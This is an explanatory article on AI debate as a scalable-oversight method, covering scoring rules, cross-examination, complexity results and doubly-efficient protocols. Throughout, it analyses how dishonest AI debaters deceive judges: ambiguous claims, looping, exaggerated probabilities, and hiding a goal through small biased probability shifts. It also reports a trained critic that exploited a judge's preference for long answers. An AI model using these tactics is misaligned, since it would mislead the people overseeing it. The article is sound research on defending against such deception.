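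Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. The right answer is eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The dishonest debater says nine, and the honest debater objects that there are eight.

To get to nine, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The second count is correct, so the honest debater objects to the first and says that there are only four primes up to 10. The next round is about this disagreement. To defend the count of five, the dishonest debater claims that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The count of three is correct (2, 3 and 5), so the honest debater objects that there is only one prime between 5 and 10.

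The judge decides the debate on this last pair of statements, and tests only a handful of numbers instead of 20. The verdict still depends on what "between" means. If it includes 5, there are two primes, 5 and 7, but the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, 7 is the only prime. Cross-examination makes the dishonest debater commit to one meaning before the honest debater decides what to attack.

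As with the primes below 2^100, this works only if the honest debater knows which part of a false total is wrong. If they had objected to the correct claim that there are four primes from 11 to 20, they would have had to defend a false objection in the next round and would probably have lost the debate despite being right about the total.

### Repairs to the structured round

Barnes and her collaborators kept looking for ways to break these rules. *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, a call for volunteers from August 2020, also offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters. The researchers accepted as judges only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges would read carefully but still find the debates difficult.

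*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) proposed remedies for several faults, but none for obfuscated arguments. One fault was that a dishonest debater could mislead with true claims, as in the bubble example, which left the honest debater no false claim to pick for the next round. The remedy was to add a question to every argument, asking which answer is better given everything the debaters have said in the round. An honest debater can choose this question as the subject of the next round and explain there why the true claims don't support the conclusion.

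Barnes and Christiano also changed the judge's task to picking the better of the debaters' competing answers to the same question. They stopped asking judges whether a claim is true because some sentences, such as "The King of France is bald", have no agreed truth value.

**Looping.** Suppose each debater proposes a subject for the next round, and one of the proposals is picked at random. A dishonest debater can then propose the same question every time, so the debate may never reach anything the judge can understand. If the debate needs ten steps to reach a claim the judge can settle, and each repetition sends it back to the start, the honest debater has to win ten random draws in a row. That takes 2,046 rounds on average.

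Barnes and Christiano's remedy was to deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to give up the points. If only one is, that debater loses the points and chooses. If both are, a random draw decides between them, and if neither is, the debate ends. A dishonest debater can still go in circles, but loses points each time.

**Exaggerated probabilities.** Debaters sometimes have to give probabilities because they are unsure. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Training debaters to win as often as possible would therefore teach them to exaggerate.

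Barnes and Christiano proposed using a proper scoring rule instead, which is a way of scoring probabilities that gives debaters the best average score when they state what they really believe. One such rule gives each debater the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. If the claim is true, the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02 points, over the honest one. If it is false, the honest debater gains ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3 points. The honest debater's average advantage is therefore:

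0.02 × 5.3 − 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.086 points

The honest debater still loses 98% of the time, but the rare wins are large enough to make honesty the better strategy.

This requires somebody to know the outcome. When nobody does, the judge's own confidence has to be used instead, and small differences between probabilities become hard to judge. Barnes and Christiano give two partly written-out honest arguments about physics puzzles, each with about 30 questions. At the points where a judge would have to decide, the largest disagreement was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to expect. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, if the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest debater says 96%, the honest debater scores better only if the judge is more than about 98.9% sure.

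**Dependent claims.** Suppose the dishonest debater's argument works only if claims A and B are both true. The honest debater knows from other evidence that one of them must be false, but doesn't know which. If the honest debater gives each claim a 50% chance of being true, a judge who treats the claims as independent will conclude there is a 25% chance that both are true, while the honest debater thinks the chance is zero.

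Barnes and Christiano's remedy was conditioning. When a debater asks a series of questions, both sides answer each one on the assumption that that debater's earlier answers were right. The honest debater can then say that A has a 50% chance of being true, and that B has no chance if A is true. This gives the right answer for the two claims together without the honest debater having to say which is false.

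### Who chooses the disputed claim

The choice of rules affects how often critics object to true claims (empty challenges) and how often they fail to object to false ones (missing challenges). In the formula for unchallenged claims, empty challenges raise *f* and missing challenges lower *d*, so both make silence weaker evidence that a claim is true.

Barnes and colleagues didn't settle who should choose among the contested objections. In their debates, they let the dishonest debater choose, to be conservative. This makes sense as a stress test, but it can't be the rule in real use, where nobody knows which debater is dishonest.

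Even if someone else chooses which objection to pursue, the debater under attack has a lot of control, because only contested objections can become the next round. Suppose the honest debater raises two good objections, one with a 90% chance of success and one with a 60% chance. The dishonest debater can cede the first and contest the second. The next round, on the second objection, then decides the whole debate, so the ceded flaw hardly matters. The honest debater would do better to raise only the stronger objection. This incentive discourages weak and empty challenges, but the judge then never hears about the real flaw behind the weaker objection. Christiano's later rule of returning to the original question after each dispute should help, because the ceded objection would count again.

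The more common approach is to let the critic choose. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained small language models to debate and included a version of this approach for comparison. The proposer splits a claim into parts, the critic picks one to attack, and this continues until they reach a claim that a reliable checker can settle. The critic has to attack something in every round, so even a completely correct argument gets a baseless challenge each time. These challenges do little harm if the checker is right. Many false parts will also go unchallenged, because a critic facing three of them can attack only one. Attacking one is enough to defeat the argument, but the judge shouldn't trust a part just because the critic attacked a different one.

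In prover-estimator debate, the proposer chooses, because a critic may know that an argument is wrong without knowing which part to attack.

### Whether a challenge costs anything

A critic has no incentive to limit its objections if it loses nothing by making them. In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's reward depended on persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, with no extra penalty for a bad objection. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques became much longer, and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. The researchers then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and penalized critiques that exceeded them.

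A word limit makes an empty challenge less persuasive, but the critic still has a strong incentive to make one. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can also leave the critic too little room to explain a real flaw. If the objection is then too short to understand, it helps the judge little more than no objection would.

Deducting points for each challenge discourages empty ones more directly, but the right deduction is hard to find. In the example with 98% and 99.99%, exposing the exaggeration is worth 0.086 points on average. If the deduction for making that claim the subject of the next round is 0.1 points, the honest debater will let the exaggeration stand.

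In Demski's scoring scheme from *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a debater gets one point for an objection that seems to defeat the previous argument and nothing for conceding. If the opponent then seems to defeat the objection, the debater who raised it loses two points. An objection is therefore worth raising only if it is more than twice as likely to convince the judge as to be defeated afterwards.

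The penalty has to be larger than the reward because the debate might end before the opponent can reply. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, and a debater has a bad objection that will convince the judge at first but lose to any reply. If the reward is one point and the penalty is two, raising the objection earns 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 points on average. If the penalty is only one point, raising it earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average, so the debater would gain by bluffing.

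The larger penalty also makes debaters more likely to withhold good challenges. A debater who expects the opponent to have a convincing but false reply may concede straight away, even with a good objection. Two honest debaters would also concede as soon as they could, and so get little practice at answering bad objections. Demski quotes a related warning from Vojtech Kovarik about any rule that makes both debaters lose when the judge is confused. If pointing out a serious flaw would raise a debater's chance of winning by 5% but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge, the debater would do better to keep quiet.

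Demski later added that he had given little argument for preferring his scheme to a zero-sum one. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell honest debaters from dishonest ones under either scheme.

### Whether the critic may agree

In many protocols, the critic has to oppose the proposer whatever it believes. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines debate this way. Each side has to defend its first answer, so every debate runs to the maximum number of turns and ends in disagreement. If 70 out of 100 answers are right, a critic that always objects makes 70 unfounded challenges and also challenges all 30 wrong answers. The judge therefore learns nothing from the fact that the critic objected, and has to decide entirely on the content of the objection.

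That work compares this with a collaborative protocol, in which both sides try to find the right answer. In each turn, they look for the crux of their disagreement, update their confidence, and either keep their answer or adopt the other side's. This should reduce empty challenges, since neither side has to defend an answer it no longer believes. But it also removes the reward for finding an error. If one side persuades the other of something false, neither side will object to it.

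Elasky and colleagues kept the two roles separate but let the critic choose, after reading the proposer's answer and before the arguments began, whether to agree or disagree with it. The critics' mistakes were mostly failures to challenge wrong answers, rather than invented faults in right ones. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, the judge still accepted fewer wrong answers than under consultancy, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often.

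However, Elasky and colleagues did not train their critics to win, and training could change which mistakes critics make. Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts for the critic they trained, telling it either to confirm correct solutions and criticise only important flaws, or to make the strongest case against every solution. The reward was the same under both prompts, so a critic that confirmed a correct solution helped the judge give the points to the proposer.

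## Cross-examination of earlier copies

Narrowing a debate to one claim helps only if the claim has a fixed meaning. The 250-character limit in the 2020 rules left little room to define terms, so dishonest debaters could make claims that were true in one sense and useful in another, then defend whichever sense suited them. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, retreats to one that is easier to defend.

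Their remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the later debate.

### One claim with two meanings

Suppose a dishonest debater argues for Y by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y. But X could mean either X1, which is true but doesn't imply Y, or X2, which implies Y but is false. The dishonest debater says it meant X1 if the honest debater disputes that X is true, and X2 if the honest debater disputes the step from X to Y. Recursion makes this harder to spot, because the next round is about only one of the two claims.

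The judge can't rule against every debater who is ambiguous, because the character limit can make honest debaters ambiguous too. If a term has only two meanings, the honest debater can ask which one its opponent intends. But some concepts take more text to explain than the judge has time to read, so every clarification leaves at least two meanings open.

This happened in a debate about an iceberg floating in a tub of water with a large air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. In fact, the water level stays the same, as it does when a floating ice cube melts. More of the ice ends up below the waterline, but the bubble no longer takes up space there.

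"The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone displaces more water after the air escapes, but the ice and air together don't. The dishonest debater could therefore talk about the ice alone when the honest debater disputed the increase in displacement, and about the ice and air together when the honest debater disputed the spill. Barnes and colleagues found that explaining this switch to the judge didn't work reliably, and they expected more trouble with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement.

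### How the questioning works

Under the 2020 rules, a debater can cross-examine instead of making an argument:

1. The questioner picks an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and writes a question about it, using at most 200 characters.
2. A copy of the debater who wrote that text answers, also in at most 200 characters. The copy is frozen at the moment of writing, so it knows nothing about what happened afterwards.
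3. The questioner can repeat the question a moderate number of times, such as ten. The copies can't communicate with each other.
4. The questioner picks one answer, and the transcript shows the judge that question and answer.

The judge only has to read the exchange the questioner quotes. Freezing a copy is easy with a language model, because the software can run the same model again on the transcript up to that point.

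In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or only the volume of ice. There are three cases:

- The copies usually answer that it means only the ice. The honest debater then attacks the step from displacement to the spill, because the water spills over only if the total displacement increases.
- The copies usually answer that it means the ice and the air. The honest debater then attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air doesn't sink but escapes.
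- The copies refuse to answer, or say that neither option is right. The honest debater rephrases the question to deal with their complaint. If they still won't answer, it quotes one of them to show the judge that its opponent is being evasive.

If the dishonest debater answered for itself, it would know which claim was under attack and could choose the convenient meaning. A frozen copy doesn't know which claim is under attack. If the copies all choose the same meaning, the honest debater knows what to attack. If each copy chooses at random between two meanings, there is about a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten copies contradicts what the dishonest debater is now saying.

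The wording of a question can still hint at the planned attack. The honest debater can avoid this by asking a neutral question before deciding which claim to dispute.

Cross-examination also lets debaters make each other take positions before the main debate starts. If both accept a claim, the judge can then take it as true. This agreement is better evidence than a lack of challenge, because a debater who says nothing may never have considered the claim. Cross-examination doesn't expose misconceptions that both debaters share.

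Frozen copies can also settle what a debater's own question means, because the judge can take the question to mean whatever the debater would have said it meant when asking it. This doesn't work for the original question, because the person who asked it can't be copied. In later experiments, Barnes and Christiano added a "question-definer", a person who explained the wording of the physics problem without seeing the debate or the answer.

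### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in an exponential number of steps. The proof may be exponentially long. NEXP contains PSPACE, and complexity theorists generally believe it is larger.

Ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE because everything the judge relies on has to fit in the transcript. A computer could work out who should win by trying the possible moves one after another, using about as much memory as one transcript takes up. Cross-examination lets the judge rely on all the answers that the frozen copies would give, which together are much larger than the transcript.

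Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a computation of 2^*n* steps, where the state of the computer at each step is too long for the judge to read. The dishonest debater claims a false final state and describes the states at the start, halfway through and at the end. If the dishonest debater had to write out the halfway state in full, the honest debater could tell which half contained an error and keep halving the disputed part, as with the primes below 2^100.

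But the dishonest debater can keep its descriptions short and ambiguous. After two rounds, the states at the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all ambiguous. Exponentially many versions of the middle state may fit some version of the start, and exponentially many may fit some version of the end, even if no version fits both. The honest debater would then need an impractical number of ordinary questions to find out which half is wrong.

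With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies from the beginning of the debate about any bit of any state, such as the seventh bit at step one million. Suppose that for every such question, the copies give one answer more than half the time. Their usual answers then define a complete table of the computation, even though nobody has written it out. Since the final state is false, the table contains a wrong step. The honest debater attacks the half that contains this step, and the debate recurses until only that step is left.

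A single step involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater describes the step as it appears in the table, the judge can see that it is wrong. If the dishonest debater changes a bit to make the step look right, the honest debater asks copies from the beginning of the debate about that bit until one contradicts the change, then quotes its answer.

This argument needs debaters with unlimited computing power, because the honest debater has to find one wrong step in an exponentially large table. The honest debater also has to know how the copies would answer questions it never asks. Barnes and colleagues assume it does, because the debaters are copies of each other and so know the same things. In practice, each debater might spend its effort on its own side and know much less about the other.

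*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* defines what such results guarantee. For every problem in the class, a judge limited to polynomial time has a strategy that makes an optimal model give the right answer. The judge may be unable to verify that answer and trusts it only because the model is optimal.

A reader objected that arguments about optimal play don't show that real systems would be safe, because physical machines can't solve problems outside P and so can't play optimally in these games. Another reader replied that the complexity classes are only an analogy, because if people could literally solve everything in P and machines could solve nothing more, machines could never solve a problem that people can't. The second reader also thought it useful to know what would happen at the optimum, just as one would trust a learning algorithm more if it provably converges given unlimited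 data and computing power.

That seems a good reason to prefer one protocol to another, but it gives little assurance about a particular debate. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could represent huge arguments cleverly enough not to need unlimited computing power, but by December 2020 they thought this was too optimistic. If the honest debater's computing power is limited, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that this much computing power could verify. If debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate can settle only questions in MA, rather than NEXP. MA is the class of questions where "yes" has a short proof that a judge can check quickly using random numbers.

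Cross-examination can't stop obfuscated arguments, because it makes a debater commit to an argument but doesn't show the opponent where the argument is wrong. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, asks whether a new protocol could bring back counterarguments and cross-examination while keeping prover-estimator debate's protection against obfuscation.

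### Substitutes for copying a person

Researchers can't freeze and copy human debaters, so Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes.

The first is backtracking. If a debater gives an answer its opponent didn't expect, the debate goes back to the round the question was about. The debater confirms the answer, and both sides replay the debate from there. Once a debate runs to the end without backtracking, each side has correctly predicted every answer it wanted to use, which has the same effect as making the other side commit in advance. But a debater that expects to lose could keep backtracking forever, so the method relies on good faith.

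The other substitute uses teams of two. Anna and Ben debate while their partners, Alice and Bob, are out of the room. Anna and Ben can write notes explaining what they mean, and the judge doesn't see these notes. If Anna suspects that Ben has changed his meaning to suit the later debate, she can challenge his answer. Bob then reads the debate and the notes, but only up to the original statement, and answers the same question. Alice reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer is Bob's. If she is right, her team wins.

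If Ben has kept to his original meaning, the two answers should be hard to tell apart. If he has changed it, Alice should do better than chance. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this when they proposed it, and readers of their post soon found loopholes:

- Alice has a 50% chance of guessing correctly even if Ben did nothing wrong. A team with only a 20% chance of winning the debate therefore gains by making a baseless challenge. One reader argued that a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of success.
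- Making a challenge lets Alice see the whole debate, so a team could challenge just to pass information to its absent partner.
- If the rules allow only one challenge per debate, the dishonest team can use it early so that the honest team can't.

One reader suggested asking Ben and Bob the same yes-or-no question, with Anna's team winning if their answers differ. This removes the guessing, but Ben and Bob could agree to always say yes. Another reader proposed randomly reversing the question for one of them, such as by asking one whether an animal is a dog and the other whether it is *not* a dog. If both say yes, they contradict each other. This works only if they can't tell which version is reversed.

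Yes-or-no questions also catch fewer tricks than open questions. In a guessing game, Ben might keep changing the secret word he is supposed to have, to avoid losing. If Anna asks for the word, Ben and Bob will probably give different ones. If she asks only whether Ben has a word in mind, both can say yes. But open questions require somebody to decide whether two differently worded answers, such as "dog" and "canine", mean the same thing.

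Barnes and Christiano later described a simpler version, in which the absent teammate answers the cross-examination questions directly. This gives debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they mean, and it avoids the guessing game.

### Objections and replies

Barnes and colleagues thought that a dishonest debater might defeat cross-examination by mixing evasion and inconsistency. For example, when asked whether it accepts claim C, it could answer that C is badly framed and neither true nor false. They reply that the debater shouldn't then be able to use C in its own argument, because the opponent can quote this answer. That seems reasonable, but honest debaters also face badly framed questions, so the judge can't treat every refusal as dishonest.

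Honest debaters can also be inconsistent. Suppose each copy of an honest debater has a 3% chance of misunderstanding a question. If the opponent asks ten copies, there is about a 26% chance that at least one misunderstands it, and the opponent can show the judge only that copy's answer. The judge could guard against this by checking how many copies gave each answer. One odd answer in ten suggests a misunderstanding, while a five-to-five split suggests that the debater has no fixed position.

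A dishonest debater can ask obscure questions to make an honest opponent more likely to give inconsistent answers. One reader's example was a more sophisticated version of the puzzle about whether a tree falling in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. The judge could ignore contradictions that don't affect the argument, but then a debater caught in a real contradiction will claim it is irrelevant. Allowing "I don't know" as an answer would help honest debaters, but it would also give dishonest ones another way to evade questions.

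Another reader asked whether an honest debater might get into trouble for using one term in two legitimate senses, such as letting *x* be 2 in one place and 4 in another. The reader thought this was unlikely because the copy sees the context of its statement.

Training might also be unstable. A dishonest debater does best when its copies agree with each other but the questioner can't predict their answers. Since the questioner is a copy of the same model, it can predict whatever the other copies can. Barnes and colleagues compare this to two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors, in which all four players are copies and teammates lose unless they choose the same move. A team that always chooses rock will lose to paper, and teammates who choose at random will match only a third of the time. A team can always gain by changing its strategy, so the researchers believe the game has no equilibrium.

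An honest debater doesn't need to be unpredictable. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy, two honest debaters are in equilibrium, even though two dishonest ones may not be. The instability between dishonest debaters could still keep training from reaching the honest equilibrium.

A more basic objection is that consistency doesn't show honesty, because a debater can prepare a false story and stick to it. Legal cross-examination has a similar limit. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026) argue that it mainly aims to give the court reason to doubt a witness's testimony through higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how far to trust other evidence. Showing that a witness is unreliable doesn't show that the testimony is false, and a witness who survives the questioning may still be wrong.

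As with silence, the strength of this evidence depends on how often false claims pass the test. Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being true, and debaters give consistent answers on 95% of true claims. If they also do so on 90% of false claims, a consistent answer raises the probability only to 71%. If they do so on only 30% of false claims, it raises the probability to 88%. Training would probably make false stories more consistent, which would make consistency weaker evidence.

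Cross-examination can be useful even if consistency alone proves nothing. A consistent false story gives the honest debater a definite claim to attack. In training, it may be enough that dishonest debaters are penalized more for inconsistency than honest ones. But the honest debater still has to find the flaw, and questioning more copies won't reveal a mistake that every copy makes.

A debater whose claims are all accurate may still have a hidden aim. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe but picks evidence that suggests neglected maintenance was to blame. They study a formal protocol that queries independent copies and has a debater report a probability at each step. By shifting every probability slightly in the same direction, the debater can reveal information about a hidden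 hypothesis with almost no effect on its chance of winning. They propose letting the critic challenge a persistent bias across many rounds. Checking *W* rounds together can detect a bias about √*W* times smaller, but gives the judge more work.

### The lack of recent tests

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this kind of cross-examination with a judge. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debaters made three rounds of arguments and could criticise each other, but they could not question an earlier copy of their opponent. Elasky and colleagues also used speeches without such questioning.

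Some papers use "cross-examination" for other methods, which can be misleading. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it for their protocol in which the critic points to one step of a computation and nobody questions an earlier copy.

The practical evidence comes mainly from Barnes and colleagues, who said that cross-examination seemed to help in their debates but gave no success rates. A proper test would compare the same debates with and without cross-examination, and measure how often the quoted answers expose a dishonest debater and how often they make an honest one look dishonest.

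## What can be proved when the judge checks only the disputed step

The PSPACE and NEXP results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved theorems that drop this assumption for the honest debater. In their protocols, the honest debater does little more work than it would need to answer the question alone, and still wins against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. They call this doubly-efficient debate because both the honest debater and the judge are efficient.

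### One faulty step

The debate is about the result of following instructions, *M*, on a question, *x*. The instructions can be a computer program or a plan in ordinary language, and some steps may require a human judgement, such as whether a contract clause is clear. The model treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns yes or no without an explanation. Following the instructions takes *T* steps. Each step writes one bit, and the last bit is the answer.

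Suppose the proposer claims that the answer is yes. The simplest protocol has three steps:

1. The proposer writes out a record of the whole computation, ending in yes.
2. The critic names one step that it says is wrong, and the earlier bits which that step depends on.
3. The judge reads those bits and carries out that one step. If the result matches the record, the proposer wins. Otherwise, the critic wins.

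If the answer is yes, an honest proposer writes a correct record, and any step the critic names will pass the check. If the answer is no, a record that ends in yes must contain a step that doesn't follow from the bits before it. An honest critic finds such a step by following the instructions itself and looking for the first place where its record differs from the proposer's.

The judge accepts the other *T* − 1 steps without reading them. This is safe because an honest critic exposes every false record. Baseless challenges to a correct record do no harm because the judge checks the disputed step reliably.

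Each honest debater needs time proportional to *T* log *T*, which is not much more than following the instructions once. The judge needs time proportional to *l* log *T*, where *l* is the length of a question put to human judgement. The judge consults human judgement only a fixed number of times, however large *T* is. The logarithm comes from the critic's message, because naming one of a million steps takes only 20 bits.

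Another version repeatedly halves the computation, as with the primes below 2^100, instead of writing out the record. The judge then has to read the full state of the computation at about log *T* points, so its time is proportional to *S* log *T*, where *S* is the amount of memory the computation uses.

In training, the debaters predict what people would say at each step, and only the judge's questions go to real people, so the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Once the model is in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the debate without human feedback. Users would trust the proposer's output as long as the critic didn't point out a flaw.

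### When people's judgements vary

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the second protocol gives each human judgement a probability of being yes. *M* now also answers yes with some probability. The theorem covers questions where that probability is above 2/3, which counts as yes, or below 1/3, which counts as no.

Probabilities create a new way to cheat, because the proposer can misstate each one by too little for anyone to notice. Over *T* steps, errors of about 1/*T* can add up to a large change in the answer. The theorem rules this out by assuming a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the answer can depend on small changes in human judgement. Let *O* be actual human judgement, *O*′ any alternative to it, and *z* a question put to either. *M* is *K*-Lipschitz if, for every *x*:

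|P(*M* says yes using *O*) − P(*M* says yes using *O*′)| < *K* × the largest value of |P(*O*(*z*) = yes) − P(*O*′(*z*) = yes)|

For example, suppose a plan goes ahead only if people approve all 100 of its steps, and each approval has a 99.9% chance. The plan then has a 90.5% chance of going ahead. If each approval has a 99.8% chance instead, that chance falls to 81.9%. A change of 0.1 percentage points in each judgement changes the result by 8.6 points, so *K* is at least 86. If the plan instead depended on only one of the 100 judgements, picked at random, the result would change by at most 0.1 points, and *K* would be about 1.

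The protocol uses a constant *D*, which is 150*K* rounded up, to set how accurate the proposer has to be:

1. At each step *t*, the proposer reports a probability *p̂* that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far.
2. Each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
3. If the result is at most *p̂*, the next bit is 1. Otherwise, it is 0.
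4. The critic can stop the debate if it thinks *p̂* is wrong.
5. If the critic stops the debate, the judge samples human judgement on that step 192*D*² ln 100 times. The critic wins if the share of 1s differs from *p̂* by at least 1/(4*D*). Otherwise, the proposer wins.
6. If the critic never stops the debate, the verdict is the last bit.

The debaters draw the random number together because a proposer who drew it alone could report the probabilities honestly but then choose whichever bits helped its case. If either debater picks its number fairly, the combined number is fair.

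The proposer can lose even if the critic stays silent, because the judge then accepts the reported probabilities but the last bit can still be no. An honest proposer whose claim is true with probability 2/3 would lose about a third of such debates.

**Why an honest proposer usually wins.** An honest proposer estimates each probability by sampling its own predictions of human judgement, and its estimates are almost always within 1/(8*D*) of the truth. If the critic stops the debate without good reason, the proposer passes the judge's test more than 98% of the time, so a dishonest critic rarely wins by stopping when the bits go against it. If the critic doesn't stop the debate, the bits come from probabilities so close to the true ones that the Lipschitz condition limits the total effect of the differences to 1/150. Allowing for sampling errors, the proposer wins with probability at least 3/5.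 Completeness is the name for this property that true claims usually win.

**Why a dishonest proposer usually loses.** An honest critic makes its own estimate at each step and stops the debate if the report differs from that estimate by 1/(2*D*) or more. It almost certainly catches any report that is wrong by 3/(4*D*) or more, and the judge's test then almost certainly confirms the error. Smaller errors may go unchallenged at every step, but the Lipschitz condition again limits their total effect to 1/150. The proposer of a false claim therefore wins with probability at most 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5, a property called soundness.

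The judge can widen the gap between 3/5 and 2/5 by repeating the debate and going with the majority result. With 101 repetitions, the honest side wins about 98% of the time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions say, among other things, to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. The proposer leaves out one study and reports a 75% chance that a person would say it is flawed. If the critic stops the debate there, human raters judge only that study, and the proposer wins if close to 75% of them say it is flawed. If all of them said so, the proposer would lose, because its claim was about how people would judge the study and its estimate was too low.

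The number of human judgements grows with *K*² but not with *T*, so the judge saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*. For the plan that needs 100 approvals, *K*² is already over 7,000.

Even when *K* is 1, the formula in step 5 requires about 20 million human judgements to settle one challenge. The raters in the caffeine example would have to agree with the proposer's 75% to within about 0.17 percentage points. The theorem shows how the number of judgements grows, but its constants are impractical.

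A computer has checked the main argument. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves the protocol correct in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify. The formal version uses slightly different constants and an outside source of randomness, and it measures running time only by the number of questions put to human judgement.

### The full argument has to be written out

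If the proposer has to find a solution as well as carry out instructions, it first writes down the solution and the reasons for it, and *M* becomes the procedure for checking them. In the caffeine example, the proposer would write its own research plan, justify each part and then carry it out. The same guarantees apply as long as people could have confirmed the solution by reading the whole argument carefully, however long that took.

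The main limit of the result is that the honest debaters can be efficient only when the argument is short enough to write out and people can judge each step. A direct count of the primes below 2^100 has about 10^30 steps, so no proposer could write it out. The 2018 protocol can settle how many there are, but only with a critic powerful enough to know which half-count is false. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by leaving out the questions where they arise.

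The debaters also have to predict human judgement accurately at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may not be able to do this, and ask whether approximately correct predictions would be enough.

The model allows for random disagreement between people, but if most people make the same mistake about a step, the judge's test confirms the mistake. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* addresses this through the instructions instead of the debate, by requiring *M* to be safe when it relies on real human judgement, including its systematic errors. The designers could, for example, have *M* ask about the same point in several ways. Debate can then show that the proposer followed *M*, but not that *M* was well designed.

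### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask how few bits a judge can read and still always reach the right verdict. They call this number Debate Query Complexity. It includes bits read from the question as well as the debate, and it does not limit how much the debaters write.

The proposer writes out the computation as a circuit, a network of logic gates that each turn two bits into one. If the circuit has *m* gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *m* + 3 bits. The critic uses log₂ *m* bits to name a gate, and the other three bits are the value the proposer gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs. The critic can also point to the last gate if its written value contradicts the proposer's answer.

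The judge therefore needs 23 bits for a circuit with about a million gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the judge needs only around 20 bits for a question a million bits long, however complex the problem, but this leaves out a constant factor that depends on the problem. If the number of gates is the square of the question's length, the judge still needs only about 43 bits, and if it is the cube, about 63.

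For harder questions in PSPACE, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate. The proposer then writes out the calculation the judge would normally do to decide who won, and the critic names a gate in it. The judge checks only that gate, without reading the rest of the debate or working out the verdict.

The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, can reach fewer than 2^*k* different positions across all possible cases. If the answer can depend on any of a million bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which takes at least 20 readings. Letting the judge choose positions at random and be wrong up to a third of the time reduces that number by at most about three.

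These figures don't measure how hard the judge's work is. Most of the 23 bits are the address of the disputed gate. Checking that gate is trivial, but checking one step of a legal or scientific argument could take an expert hours. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open whether the judge can read so little when the debaters' computing power is limited.

### Picking a step at random

A critic with limited computing power may be unable to check every step of a long argument. The protocol by Li and colleagues doesn't require the critic to know which step is false. The proposer splits a claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. The critic then either shows that the conclusion depends too delicately on these answers, and the proposer loses, or picks one of the smaller claims at random to examine next. After a fixed number of levels, *h*, the judge compares the proposer's last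 answer with human judgement.

Suppose a statistical assumption is justified if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. The proposer says 66 do. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do, so the proposer has lied about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a one in four chance of picking a lie. If the proposer had said 50 papers support the assumption, a single lie would be enough to create a false majority, and the critic's chance could be as low as one in 50.

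The measure of an argument's delicacy, ρ, is called fractional block sensitivity. Each smaller claim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in any group of claims must add up to at least 1 if changing the answers to that group would reverse the conclusion. ρ is the smallest possible total of the weights. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50, each gets a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. An argument whose 50 claims must all be true also has a ρ of 50.

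The critic picks each of the proposer's answers with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If the proposer's conclusion is false, correcting the false answers would reverse it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. The critic therefore picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Over *h* levels, the proposer of a false claim loses with probability at least 1/ρ^*h*.

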